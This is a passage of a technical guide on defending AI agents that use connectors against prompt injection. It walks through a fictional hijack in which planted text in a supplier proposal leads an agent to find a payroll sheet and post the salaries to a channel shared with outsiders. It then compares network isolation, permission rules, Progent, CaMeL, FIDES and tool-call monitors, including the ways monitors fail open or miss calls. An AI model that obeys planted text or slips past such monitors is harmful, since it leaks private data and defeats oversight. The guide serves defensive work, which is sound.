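All of this applies only when the connector's requests pass through the customer's network, which a hosted connector's requests don't. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that Claude connects to remote MCP servers from Anthropic's cloud, even when the person is using the desktop app. Locally configured MCP servers use the local network, and according to Anthropic's questions and answers for connector developers, Claude Code connects directly from the user's computer.

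OpenAI's API works similarly. A developer lists a remote MCP server in a request, and OpenAI's servers call it and add its output to the model's context. The developer receives a record of each call's arguments and output. By default, OpenAI asks for the developer's approval before sharing any data with the server. If the developer has turned approvals off, the record is still useful for logging, but it arrives after the call has taken effect.

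If the fictional assistant were a product of this kind, the manager's laptop would exchange encrypted traffic only with the AI provider. The search for "payroll", the sheet and the post would travel between the provider's cloud and the two services. Call 6 would not pass through the company's proxy or network DLP scanner, much as the stolen data in ShadowLeak did not pass through the employer's gateway. If the company decrypted the manager's traffic to the provider, it could read her request, the final answer and perhaps some account of the tools used, but it could not block the post. A scanner built into the messaging service would still receive the message, but it would prevent the theft only if it acted before anyone in the channel could read the salaries.

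The agent's own sandbox doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes strong isolation for cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Each session gets a temporary sandbox, and all traffic leaving it passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. But Anthropic's servers make the connector calls outside the sandbox, so connector tokens never enter it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that an organisation's network permissions do not apply to MCP servers or to the web search and fetch tools.

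For Enterprise customers, network access is off by default. An agent could still make all seven calls under that setting if a user has connected the document store and the messaging service and approves the posting tool. An administrator could easily misread the setting as meaning that no data can leave.

Endpoint security software records processes and files on employees' machines, but when Cowork runs locally, the code it writes executes in a virtual machine that this software cannot inspect. Anthropic now has a beta feature that lets a company run its endpoint sensor inside the virtual machine. The sensor would help against malicious commands, but the seven calls don't run any.

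A company might also configure its document store to accept requests only from certain network addresses. With a hosted connector, those addresses belong to the AI provider. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* warns that such a list identifies traffic from OpenAI's network, not from a particular user or workspace. Anthropic says that Claude Tag, which is in public beta, shares its address range with other Anthropic services and that customers cannot get dedicated addresses. The restriction can block someone using a stolen token from an unlisted address, but it cannot distinguish a hijacked session from an ordinary one.

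Some customers can choose where connector traffic starts. OpenAI says that connections in its Agents API, a service for running agents, can start from the managed service or from the customer's own sandbox. Anthropic says that in a deployment called Claude Desktop on 3P, the desktop app connects to company-managed remote MCP servers and can use a corporate proxy. A company that relies on its network to inspect connector traffic needs an arrangement that sends the traffic through that network, and should check this for each connector, since one product may use several routes.

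### What isolation does achieve

NVIDIA's guidance requires blocking network access to arbitrary sites, file writes outside the agent's workspace, and writes to the agent's configuration files. Together, these controls stop a hijacked coding agent from opening a remote shell for the attacker, uploading a directory of keys, or altering a file that runs at the next login. They are meant for attacks like the one Forever Security found, in which planted instructions told a coding agent to install malware and steal session tokens.

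Keeping tokens out of the agent's environment also helps, because an attacker who steals a token can use it from another machine until it expires or the company revokes it. Without a token, the attacker can only steer the agent, and is limited to the tools it has and the length of the session.

File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out the files it can read, and that without file isolation, it could alter the system to gain network access. A monitor of tool calls depends on both, because an agent with a shell and an open network could send the salaries out without using the messaging tool, whose records would not show it. With isolation in place, an attacker is largely limited to the connectors, whose calls the monitor records.

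Sandboxing the shell does not fully isolate a prompt injection when the agent has connectors. Anthropic's documentation places MCP servers outside the shell sandbox and says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes a broader claim, that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" and cannot affect the user's overall security. Its example is the theft of SSH keys, the files that let a developer log in to other machines, and the claim is reasonable for commands inside a well-configured sandbox.

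NVIDIA claims its required controls give strong protection against indirect prompt injection, but its guidance covers coding agents that run commands on a developer's machine. NVIDIA allows network access for properly configured remote MCP servers, the route the salary data took. It also excludes the risks of manipulated output from AI tools, treating these as the user's responsibility.

### Limiting the workspace or the recipient

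A stronger proxy, one that reads application traffic, could allow the company's own account on a service and block all others. Several services support this. Slack's guide for administrators explains how to set up a proxy that decrypts traffic to slack.com and adds two headers (extra lines in the web request) that identify the company and list its approved workspaces. Slack then refuses access to any other workspace.

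Notion's *Network control* and OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describe equivalent headers, and *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists others for Google Workspace and Dropbox.

These headers close a gap in host allowlists. An attacker can open an account on the same service the company uses, and an agent sending data to that account would contact a permitted host. Blocking the request requires a proxy that has the identifiers of the company's own accounts and can decrypt the traffic, and a service that honours the header. Slack's guide describes people signing in, so a company should test whether the header also restricts a connector that presents an access token.

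Call 6 would still succeed, because the manager's token belongs to the company's own workspace and the post comes from an approved account. The outside firm reads the post from its side of the shared channel.

To stop call 6, the proxy would have to read the channel identifier and compare it with a list of channels that have outside members. It would need to parse each service's format, or the format of the tool call if the connector is a remote MCP server. Someone would also have to keep the list current, since an employee can share a channel with another firm at any time.

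With that information, a rule against posting to channels with outside members would stop call 6 and allow call 7. A company whose agents never need to write to outsiders should have such a rule. But it is still a permission rule, even if a proxy enforces it, because it narrows what the manager's token can do. The framework or the messaging service could enforce it equally well. It would also stop the agent from answering the outside firm in that channel when the manager wants it to.

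The company could narrow the rule to refuse posts to shared channels only after the agent has read the payroll sheet. The proxy would then have to store a record of call 5 and match call 6 to the same session. The rule would still be fixed, but it would depend on the order of events.

The proxy needs a baseline of past sessions to check whether this employee's agent normally posts to that channel. To check whether the manager wanted the message sent there, it needs her original request, which is not part of the call to the messaging service. A proxy that makes either check is a behavioural monitor, and it needs the same records and risks the same false alarms as one placed anywhere else.

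Decryption also makes the proxy a valuable target, because every token and document passes through it in readable form. Some command-line tools on macOS reject the proxy's certificate, and Anthropic's suggested fix is a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation. With a hosted connector, the company still would not see call 6 even if it decrypted traffic at the proxy, so a rule about recipients would have to run at the AI provider, the MCP server or the messaging service.

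## Why permission checks allow the calls, and what stricter rules would stop

The document store and the messaging service receive all seven calls in readable form, whichever network the calls come from, and both services check permissions before acting. These checks still allow all seven calls, because a permission check does not depend on the reason for a request.

### What a permission check computes

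A permission check is a function with three inputs:

allow(identity, operation, resource) = yes or no

The identity comes from the access token, the operation is an action such as reading or posting, and the resource is a document or a channel. A typical service allows the call if the token's scopes include the operation and the resource's access list lets that person perform it. Companies often grant access to roles, such as "operations manager", instead of to individuals. Roles shorten the lists, but a person's role follows from their identity, so the function still has the same three inputs.

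| Call | Identity | Operation | Resource | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Search | Document store | Yes |
| 2 | Manager | Read | Proposal A | Yes |
| 3 | Manager | Read | Proposal B | Yes |
| 4 | Manager | Search | Document store | Yes |
| 5 | Manager | Read | Payroll sheet | Yes |
| 6 | Manager | Post | Shared channel | Yes |
| 7 | Manager | Post | #procurement | Yes |

A permission check always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Suppose the manager asks the agent on another day to look up a salary, and then to tell the outside firm in the shared channel that a delivery will be late. Her requests produce the same inputs as calls 5 and 6, so a check that blocked the theft would also block them. Only the source of the instruction or the purpose of the call would distinguish the two cases, and neither is an input. Some services also consider the time, the device or the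 network address, but these could easily be the same in both sessions.

### How permitted calls add up to a leak

A company's rule about salaries is that nobody outside a certain group may read them, wherever they end up. At call 5, the document store confirms that the manager may read the sheet. At call 6, the messaging service confirms that she may post in the channel. Neither service tests the salary rule, because neither compares the channel's members with the people who may read the sheet. The messaging service also has no record that the text came from the sheet. When the manager works by hand, the company relies on her not to paste salaries into a shared channel. The agent has the same permissions, but planted text can override its judgement.

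*Unified sandboxed agent runtime*, a draft catalogue entry from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists the threat that agents may "chain individually authorized calls into unauthorized outcomes". A companion entry, *Tool selection, parameter, and sequencing manipulation*, recommends restricting the order in which an agent may use its tools and checking each call's arguments.

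The same kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an outside service. The agent is permitted to take each step, but together they expose the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model.

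They then compared this case with a harmless one, in which the copied file held only a debugging setting. A sandbox with one fixed policy allowed both, and a policy without network access would have blocked both. Their prototype distinguished the two because it applied a new policy before each call. If the session already contained a sensitive file, the policy for the publishing step either hid that file or cut off the network. They tested three scenarios, each replayed from a recorded session in a harmless and a harmful version, and supplied the right policies themselves. The test shows that a rule can distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one if it takes the session's history into account, but not where a company would get such rules.

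The prototype in effect adds a fourth input to the function. The stricter rules below either do something similar or make the function allow fewer calls.

### Narrower and short-lived tokens

A company could give the agent a token that covers only the folder of supplier documents. Call 5 would then fail, and the salaries would stay in the store. The company could also limit the messaging token to #procurement, which would stop call 6 but allow call 7. Token scopes often allow an operation across a whole service, so the company may need to give the agent a separate account with its own folders and channels. The manager could not then use this agent for her payroll work, and would have to use a second agent or do that work by hand.

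Short token lifetimes would not prevent the theft. Call 7 comes after call 6 and uses the same token, so a token that lasts long enough to produce the manager's summary also lasts long enough for the theft. Expiry limits only the use of stolen tokens, and this attack does not involve one.

The nearest published measurement is of a defence called the tool filter, in which a model picks the tools that a request needs and removes the others before the agent starts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an unprotected agent carried out 152 planted attacks, and the tool filter reduced this to 20. The filter would not protect the fictional manager, because her request needs the search, read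 and post tools and the attacker needs no others. Stopping call 6 would require a limit on the tool's arguments, such as the channel.

### Asking the user

Many agents ask the user to approve certain calls before making them. An approval request at call 6 would come in time to prevent the theft, and if it showed the channel and the full text, the manager would have all the information she needs to refuse.

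In practice, the permission prompt might show only that the agent wants to post a message. She asked for a post and expects one prompt about it, and the first prompt she sees is for call 6. If she had previously chosen to always allow the posting tool, she would see no prompt.

A company could instead require approval for every call. An ordinary session with this request would then produce four prompts (calls 1, 2, 3 and 7), all for harmless calls. People who see hundreds of such prompts tend to stop reading them. Costa and colleagues warn of this "confirmation fatigue", and Adam and colleagues raise the same objection, but neither group measured how often tired users approve a harmful call. Prompts are probably most useful when rare and specific, for instance when the agent is about to post outside the company for the first time in a session.

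### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025 as a guide for people who design agents. It draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft and names three properties that a session can have:

- the agent processes input that an attacker could have written;
- the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

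A session may have any two of these properties without supervision. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The third property includes making changes, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

The manager's session has all three properties. She cannot drop the untrusted input, because outsiders wrote the proposals. Taking away the payroll sheet would protect the salaries, but the suppliers' prices are also private, and the summary needs them. The third property is the easiest to give up, because the agent can show her the summary and she can post it herself. That would prevent call 6 and take her only a few seconds. The same change would remove most of the value of an agent that answers two hundred emails a night.

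An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post messages, but has no private data, complies with the rule. Planted text could still make it publish a false announcement.

Meta offered the rule as design advice, without benchmark results, but Costa and colleagues measured something close to it. They gave an ordinary agent a check that refuses most consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context. No planted attack succeeded, but the agent's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 37.0% on office tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. Most of the lost tasks were ordinary requests that involved untrusted text. Completion of travel tasks did not fall, because many of them use tools that the check permits even after the agent has read such text.

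### Permissions written for each request

A company can also give the agent a new set of permissions for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model, which reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about tool names and arguments before the agent has read anything from outside. For the manager's request, the rules might allow the agent to search and read supplier documents, and to post only if the channel is #procurement. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. Under those rules it would block call 6 however persuasive the planted text was, because no language model takes part in the check. It would also block call 5, unless the company left all reading tools open, as Shi and colleagues did for non-sensitive reading tools in their AgentDojo test.

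Some requests don't reveal in advance what they will need. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, the agent has to read the list before anyone knows which tools it requires. Progent's model can therefore propose new rules after a tool result. By then it may have read planted text, so a solver, a program that proves statements about logical formulas, checks the proposal. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

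A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other proposal needs approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool result contains an attacker's text. This criticism seems to apply to a version without the solver. In the current version, the attacker's text can still trigger a request for more permissions, but the request takes effect only if it is approved, so the protection depends on who or what approves it.

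With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. Without later updates, the initial rules brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%.

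When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of rule updates were expansions that needed a decision. This suggests a way to avoid approval fatigue, because the user sees a prompt only when the agent needs something new. But according to the appendix, the test assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a busy manager would do.

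Shi and colleagues also state that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. They left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which planted text persuades the agent to choose a different one of the available hotels.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Planted text can change the agent's plan because the model that chooses the tool calls also reads the documents. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates these jobs. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a version of Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

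For the manager's request, the program would find the proposals, have the quarantined model summarise them, and post the result to #procurement. It would have no step that searches for payroll or posts to the shared channel. The planted text would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot add steps, so calls 4, 5 and 6 would not happen.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the agent more freedom to plan as it goes. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. FIDES then applies two rules before a call:

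- A consequential call may go ahead only if it comes from a trusted context.
- The agent may send data with permitted readers S to a channel with members R only if R ⊆ S.

The payroll sheet's readers might be the manager and the payroll team. The shared channel includes the outside firm, so R is not a subset of S, and the reader rule blocks call 6. Neither the document store nor the messaging service compares R with S.

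In an ordinary agent, a check on the same labels would also block call 7. After call 3 the context is untrusted because it contains Proposal B, and after call 5 it is restricted to the few people allowed to read the payroll sheet. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context a model used to write the summary, so the summary gets the strictest labels of anything in the context.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner receives a name such as "document 2" instead of the text. It has a quarantined model summarise that variable, stores the summary in another one, and posts it to #procurement without either text entering the planner's context. The company can require the channel to come from trusted input while allowing the message to contain untrusted text. Call 7 then passes if everyone in #procurement is allowed to read the proposals. Costa and colleagues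 work through an almost identical task, in which the agent summarises three emails and sends the summary over Slack. They point out that an email could still corrupt the summary, for example by making it empty.

When the planner needs information from untrusted text, FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed set of values. For example, when the quarantined model checks whether an email contains a meeting request, it can return only yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

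FIDES allowed no real attacks on AgentDojo with its rules switched on, compared with 21 without them. This result depends on correct labels, and the researchers had an advantage because they marked as untrusted every field that a benchmark attack uses. A company would have to decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to and who may read each document.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same rules. In every environment, however, it completed fewer tasks than an agent with no protection.

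| Environment | No protection | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple averages of the three columns are about 84%, 42% and 50%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and a stronger model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably do better still. Other failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent.

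### What later tests found

AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that fix a plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page that tells the agent to log in first, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

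| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The tasks-completed columns come from sessions without an attack. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent finished 32 of the 60 tasks and Progent finished four. CaMeL finished none, so its perfect security score has no value here. Li and colleagues explain that CaMeL's program cannot adapt to what the agent finds. Progent's model made mistakes assigning permissions over larger sets of tools, which accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also begins with a plan, but a validator can accept changes to it. DRIFT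 did best of the four, though Li and two co-authors also helped create it.

Results may be somewhat better today because the models are old, though Li and colleagues say the defences still struggled with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5. They cite Progent under an earlier title, so its current design may do better. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that asked would stop and fail the task, whereas a real user could have answered.

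Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested how well defences resist attacks that adapt to them. Rules about actions resisted these attacks better than filters that look for suspicious text. One such filter, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones through. Against Progent, the adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on that model, well above the 1.0% that Progent's creators report for GPT-4o but still low. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss from using CaMeL "comparatively modest", which is hard to reconcile with this result. Progent and ROPE each reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE is a newer system, built by Ma and some of the same colleagues, that tracks where arguments come from.

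Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves open. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user let outside content decide the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two categories where the user named the action. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% in all three categories. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by granting only read-only tools on many open requests, which stops the attacker but can also stop the user's own task.

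A company can therefore use its own requests to estimate how much legitimate work strict rules would block. The rules should block little if most requests name the action and the destination, as the manager's does. If employees mostly ask the agent to deal with whatever has arrived, the AgentDyn results give a better estimate.

### The hijacks that remain

With the manager's request worded as it was, Progent's rules, CaMeL's fixed program, FIDES's reader lists or a token limited to #procurement would each prevent the theft, whatever the outsider wrote in Proposal B. The theft needs a document and a channel that her task doesn't, and a rule can specify both. A company whose agents mainly handle requests like hers should adopt one of these rules before it builds a monitor, because a rule blocks the call outright and works the same way every time.

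A small change to the request removes this advantage. Suppose the manager asks the agent to post feedback for the bidder in the shared channel, including how Proposal B compares with Proposal A. Even without an injection, the message then draws on both proposals and goes to an outsider. If text in Proposal B makes the agent include Proposal A's exact prices, the hijacked session uses the same tools, documents and channel as a normal one and differs only in the wording of the message.

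The token has to permit the post for the agent to do its job. Progent's rules would allow it, since they can specify the channel but can hardly specify the wording of feedback that nobody has written yet. FIDES would block the post because the outside firm may not read Proposal A, but it would block honest feedback for the same reason. An exception for feedback would allow both. FIDES could instead restrict the comparison to "cheaper", "similar" or "more expensive". A choice among three values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is far too little to leak a price list. This works if the manager accepts feedback with standard wording.

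Open-ended requests leave a similar gap. If she asks the agent to handle the suppliers' emails, a supplier may legitimately ask for a document, a meeting or a payment, and an attacker can ask for the same things. A rule strict enough to block the attacker's requests would also block many from real suppliers.

Some manipulation needs no additional call. Injected text in Proposal B could make the agent favour that proposal in the summary it writes in call 7. None of these rules would reliably prevent that, and a monitor of tool calls would have little evidence of it, because the sequence of calls is the one the manager wanted.

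A monitor has more evidence to use in the feedback and email cases. The agent's earlier feedback messages may never have contained a rival's prices, and the manager did not ask it to send any. Using the first fact requires records of past sessions, and using the second requires an action monitor that reads the manager's request. Both checks depend on a judgement about what is normal or intended, so unlike a comparison of two sets, they will sometimes be wrong.

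## Where to put the monitor and what it must record

Where a company places a monitor determines what information the monitor has for judging a tool call and whether it can stop a harmful call before it runs. The company can use a hook, a program that the framework runs before each tool call, or route tool calls through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. It can also audit the logs of finished sessions.

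### What each position sees

| | Hook before each call | Gateway | Audit of finished sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | The proposed call, plus whatever context the framework passes on | Each call and its result, but seldom the user's request | The whole session, as far as the log covers it |
| What it misses | Tools for which the framework runs no hook | Built-in tools and connectors that bypass the gateway | Anything the log leaves out |
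| Can it stop call 6? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delay for the user | The monitor's decision time on each call | The same, plus an extra network step | None |
| Fitting responses | Block, or hold for approval | Block, hold, withhold a result or revoke a token | Investigate, revoke tokens, delete the post |

A hook can have the best information about why the agent is making a call, because the framework holds the user's request and everything the agent has read. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, sends an outside monitor the user's message, the recent chat, the outputs of earlier tools, and the proposed tool with its input values. In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the monitor blocks the email because the agent has put a stranger's address in the blind-copy field. The agent runs on Microsoft's servers,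 but a company using the agent can run the monitor on its own servers, so it can inspect a hosted agent's calls if the vendor provides such a hook.

A gateway suits a company that runs agents on several frameworks, because one monitor can cover them all. The gateway can also withhold a result, for instance by returning an error at call 3 if a scanner finds suspicious text in Proposal B. But it does not receive the manager's request unless the framework adds it, and without a session identifier it may be unable to group her calls correctly. A hosted assistant will use the gateway only if the company can register it in place of the original remote MCP server.

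An audit can take as long as it needs and can use everything that happened after a suspicious call. It mainly requires computing time and staff to read its findings. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explores reducing the computing time by combining structured checks of the trace with audits by a language model, so that the model has less text to process.

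### The last moment to act

| Time of the decision | New evidence | Can it prevent the loss? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before call 4 | A search for "payroll" during a task about proposals | Yes | Record it and apply stricter checks to later calls |
| Before call 5 | The agent is about to open the payroll sheet | Yes | Hold the call for approval |
| Before call 6 | Salaries addressed to a channel with outside members | Yes | Block the call and end the session |
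| After call 6 | The messaging service has accepted the post | No | Delete the post and revoke the messaging token |
| After call 7 | The complete trace | No | Investigate |

The evidence is strongest just before call 6, when the monitor has both the salaries and their destination. After that call, the monitor can only limit how many people read the salaries.

A monitor that works in real time may still detect a harmful action only after it has happened. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks an agent after each step, which consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the result. If the detector finds an anomaly, it halts the agent before the next step. To prevent the post in call 6, such a monitor would have to react by call 5, because it would judge call 6 only after the post had gone out. The design suits the errors that the paper discusses, such as endless loops and invented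 tool parameters, because an agent can usually make one of these without lasting damage.

Revoking a token between calls 5 and 6 can also prevent the loss. A company with no hook in its hosted assistant might receive the document store's log entry for call 5 and revoke the messaging token at once. But the agent may make call 6 within seconds, before the log entry arrives. Revocation is more dependable for stopping further thefts.

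### How hooks behave in three products

Claude Code, Copilot Studio and the agents that Google runs in remote sandboxes through its Gemini API all support a check before a tool call. The table is based on Anthropic's and Microsoft's documentation and on *হুক*, the Bengali edition of Google's guide to hooks.

| | Claude Code | Copilot Studio | Google's sandboxed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that trigger the check | Nearly all, including MCP tools | All, if a model plans the agent's steps | Built-in code and file tools only |
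| Possible answers | Allow, deny, ask the user, defer | Allow, block | Allow, deny |
| Time limit | 600 seconds by default | 1 second | 30 seconds by default |
| If the check fails or times out | Call continues to the normal permission check, unless the company sets it to block | Call goes ahead by default | Call goes ahead |
| After a block | Model receives the reason and continues | Agent stops and tells the user | Model receives the reason and continues |

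Google's hooks run only for the sandbox's own tools. They can stop a destructive shell command, but they would not run for any of the seven calls if the two connectors were external MCP servers. Google also warns that an agent with permission to write files could change the hook's configuration, and recommends loading that configuration from a read-only source when tamper resistance matters. In Claude Code, users cannot use their own settings to switch off hooks that an administrator has defined in managed settings.

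All three products let the call proceed by default when the monitor fails. This keeps a broken script from stopping everyone's work, but the company loses the monitor's protection whenever it is down. Claude Code has a setting that blocks the call instead. Copilot Studio has a similar one, which Microsoft describes as covering both errors and late answers, but the same page says the agent proceeds if it receives no decision within one second. The feature is still in preview, so a company should test what happens when its monitor answers slowly.

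Small configuration mistakes can also disable a hook. In Claude Code, a pattern that contains only a server's name matches none of that server's tools, and if the script path is mistyped, Claude Code shows an error notice but still lets the call through. A harmless test call that the hook should block will reveal either mistake.

If Copilot Studio's monitor used its full second on every call, the manager would wait up to seven seconds longer for her summary. A company can reduce this delay by making only consequential calls wait for the monitor. In the fictional session these are calls 6 and 7, so the extra delay would be at most two seconds. The monitor still has to record the earlier calls, but Claude Code can do this with a background hook, which adds no delay and cannot block anything.

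### Choosing a response

Blocking only call 6 would protect the salaries and still let the agent post the summary in call 7. But Proposal B would remain in the context, and the agent might act on it again. Google's documentation presents it as an advantage that a model can read the reason for a refusal and choose another way to proceed. In a hijacked session, that other way may also serve the attacker. Stopping the agent, as Copilot Studio does, is therefore safer when the monitor is confident, although after a false alarm the user gets no answer. A company could also let the session continue but require approval for every later post.

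Holding a call for approval is appropriate when the evidence is weaker, as with call 5. Claude Code's "ask" response shows the user a permission prompt, and its "defer" response pauses an unattended session until another program supplies an answer. An agent that works through email at night could leave its doubtful calls for the morning. But if the model makes several tool calls in one turn, Claude Code ignores "defer" and the call continues to the normal permission check, so a company should deny a dangerous call instead of deferring it.

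A blocked call should also produce an alert, which can require separate configuration. Microsoft's security product Defender evaluates the intent and destination of each planned action in Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft's setup instructions, if an administrator has not connected Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but the alerts do not appear in the Defender portal. The company would then stop call 6 without learning that Proposal B contained planted text, and the next employee's agent could read the same document.

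An investigator can follow the trace back from call 6 to Proposal B, then remove the document and search for every other session that read it. The search should also cover the agent's memory, where an attack like ZombieAgent can persist. If the post went out, the company has to ask the outside firm who read the post.

### What to record for each call

A record useful for both blocking and investigation needs some information about the session and some about each call. For the fictional session, the first part would contain a session number, the manager's identity, her request word for word, the version of the assistant and the exact version of the model. The second part would look like this for calls 3 to 6:

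| Field | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 | Call 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | read_doc | search_docs | read_doc | post_message |
| Arguments | Identifier of Proposal B | "payroll" | Identifier of the payroll sheet | Shared channel; message text |
| Destination and its members | Agent's context | Agent's context | Agent's context | Shared channel; includes the outside firm |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential supplier data | Document titles | Restricted to the manager and payroll team | Restricted to the manager and payroll team |
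| Origin of each input | Identifier from call 1 | Word found in the result of call 3, not in the request | Identifier from call 4 | Channel name from call 3; salaries from call 5 |
| Result | Proposal B, written by an outsider | Title and identifier of the payroll sheet | Salaries | Message accepted |

The record should also include the time of each call and the monitor's decision. The monitor has to record channel membership at the time of the call, because an employee may add or remove the outside firm later. The agent's context is also a destination, and its entry could name the model provider, which receives everything in the context.

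No product log described here has all these fields. Copilot Studio's request to the monitor contains the arguments, the user's message and earlier results, but has no field for the model version, the sensitivity of the data or the members of a channel. The request may also include the model's explanation for choosing the tool. In a hijacked session, that explanation comes from the hijacked model, so the monitor should not treat it as proof of the user's intent.

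Microsoft's audit logs for its Copilot products fill some of the gaps. They list each document or email the agent accessed, with its sensitivity label and a marker for any injection attack that Microsoft detected in it. They also have fields for the versions of the agent and the model. But they identify the user's messages only by number, so an investigator has to get the text from another source.

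In Claude Code, the hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name, its arguments and, for a connector, the source of the server's definition. Another hook receives the user's request, and others run after a call succeeds or fails. A company has to combine the output of these hooks to build a complete record. It also needs a separate hook to record the model version, because the one that runs before a tool call doesn't receive it.

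Some text enters the context without a tool call. When a Claude Code user attaches a file by typing its name after an @ sign, the framework normally inserts the contents directly and runs no tool hook. If the manager had attached Proposal B this way, the trace would contain no call 3 and would not show where the word "payroll" came from. The record should therefore include attachments and stored memories as well as tool results.

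Logs can also have unintended gaps. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, August 2025) covered a researcher's discovery that audit events for Copilot's use of SharePoint files lacked some expected details. Microsoft has fixed that gap, but a company can check for others by running a session with known calls and comparing them with the log.

### Linking results to later arguments

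The origin field lets the monitor link separate calls as evidence of a leak. Reading the payroll sheet and posting to a shared channel may both be normal for the manager, but posting text that came from the payroll sheet is much harder to explain.

The simplest way to find such a link is to search for parts of an earlier result in a later argument. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, links call i to a later call j if either condition holds:

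- the first 50 characters of call i's result appear in call j's arguments;
- one of the first five words of call i's result has more than four characters and appears in call j's arguments.

The method skips results longer than 1,000 characters, to avoid accidental matches.

In the fictional session, this method would probably link call 4 to call 5, because a short search result is likely to begin with the title or identifier that the agent then uses. It would probably miss the two most important links, from Proposal B to the search for "payroll" and from the salaries to the post, because Proposal B and the payroll sheet are both likely to exceed 1,000 characters. A company can do better by searching each entire result for distinctive items, such as document identifiers, channel names, account numbers and whole table rows.

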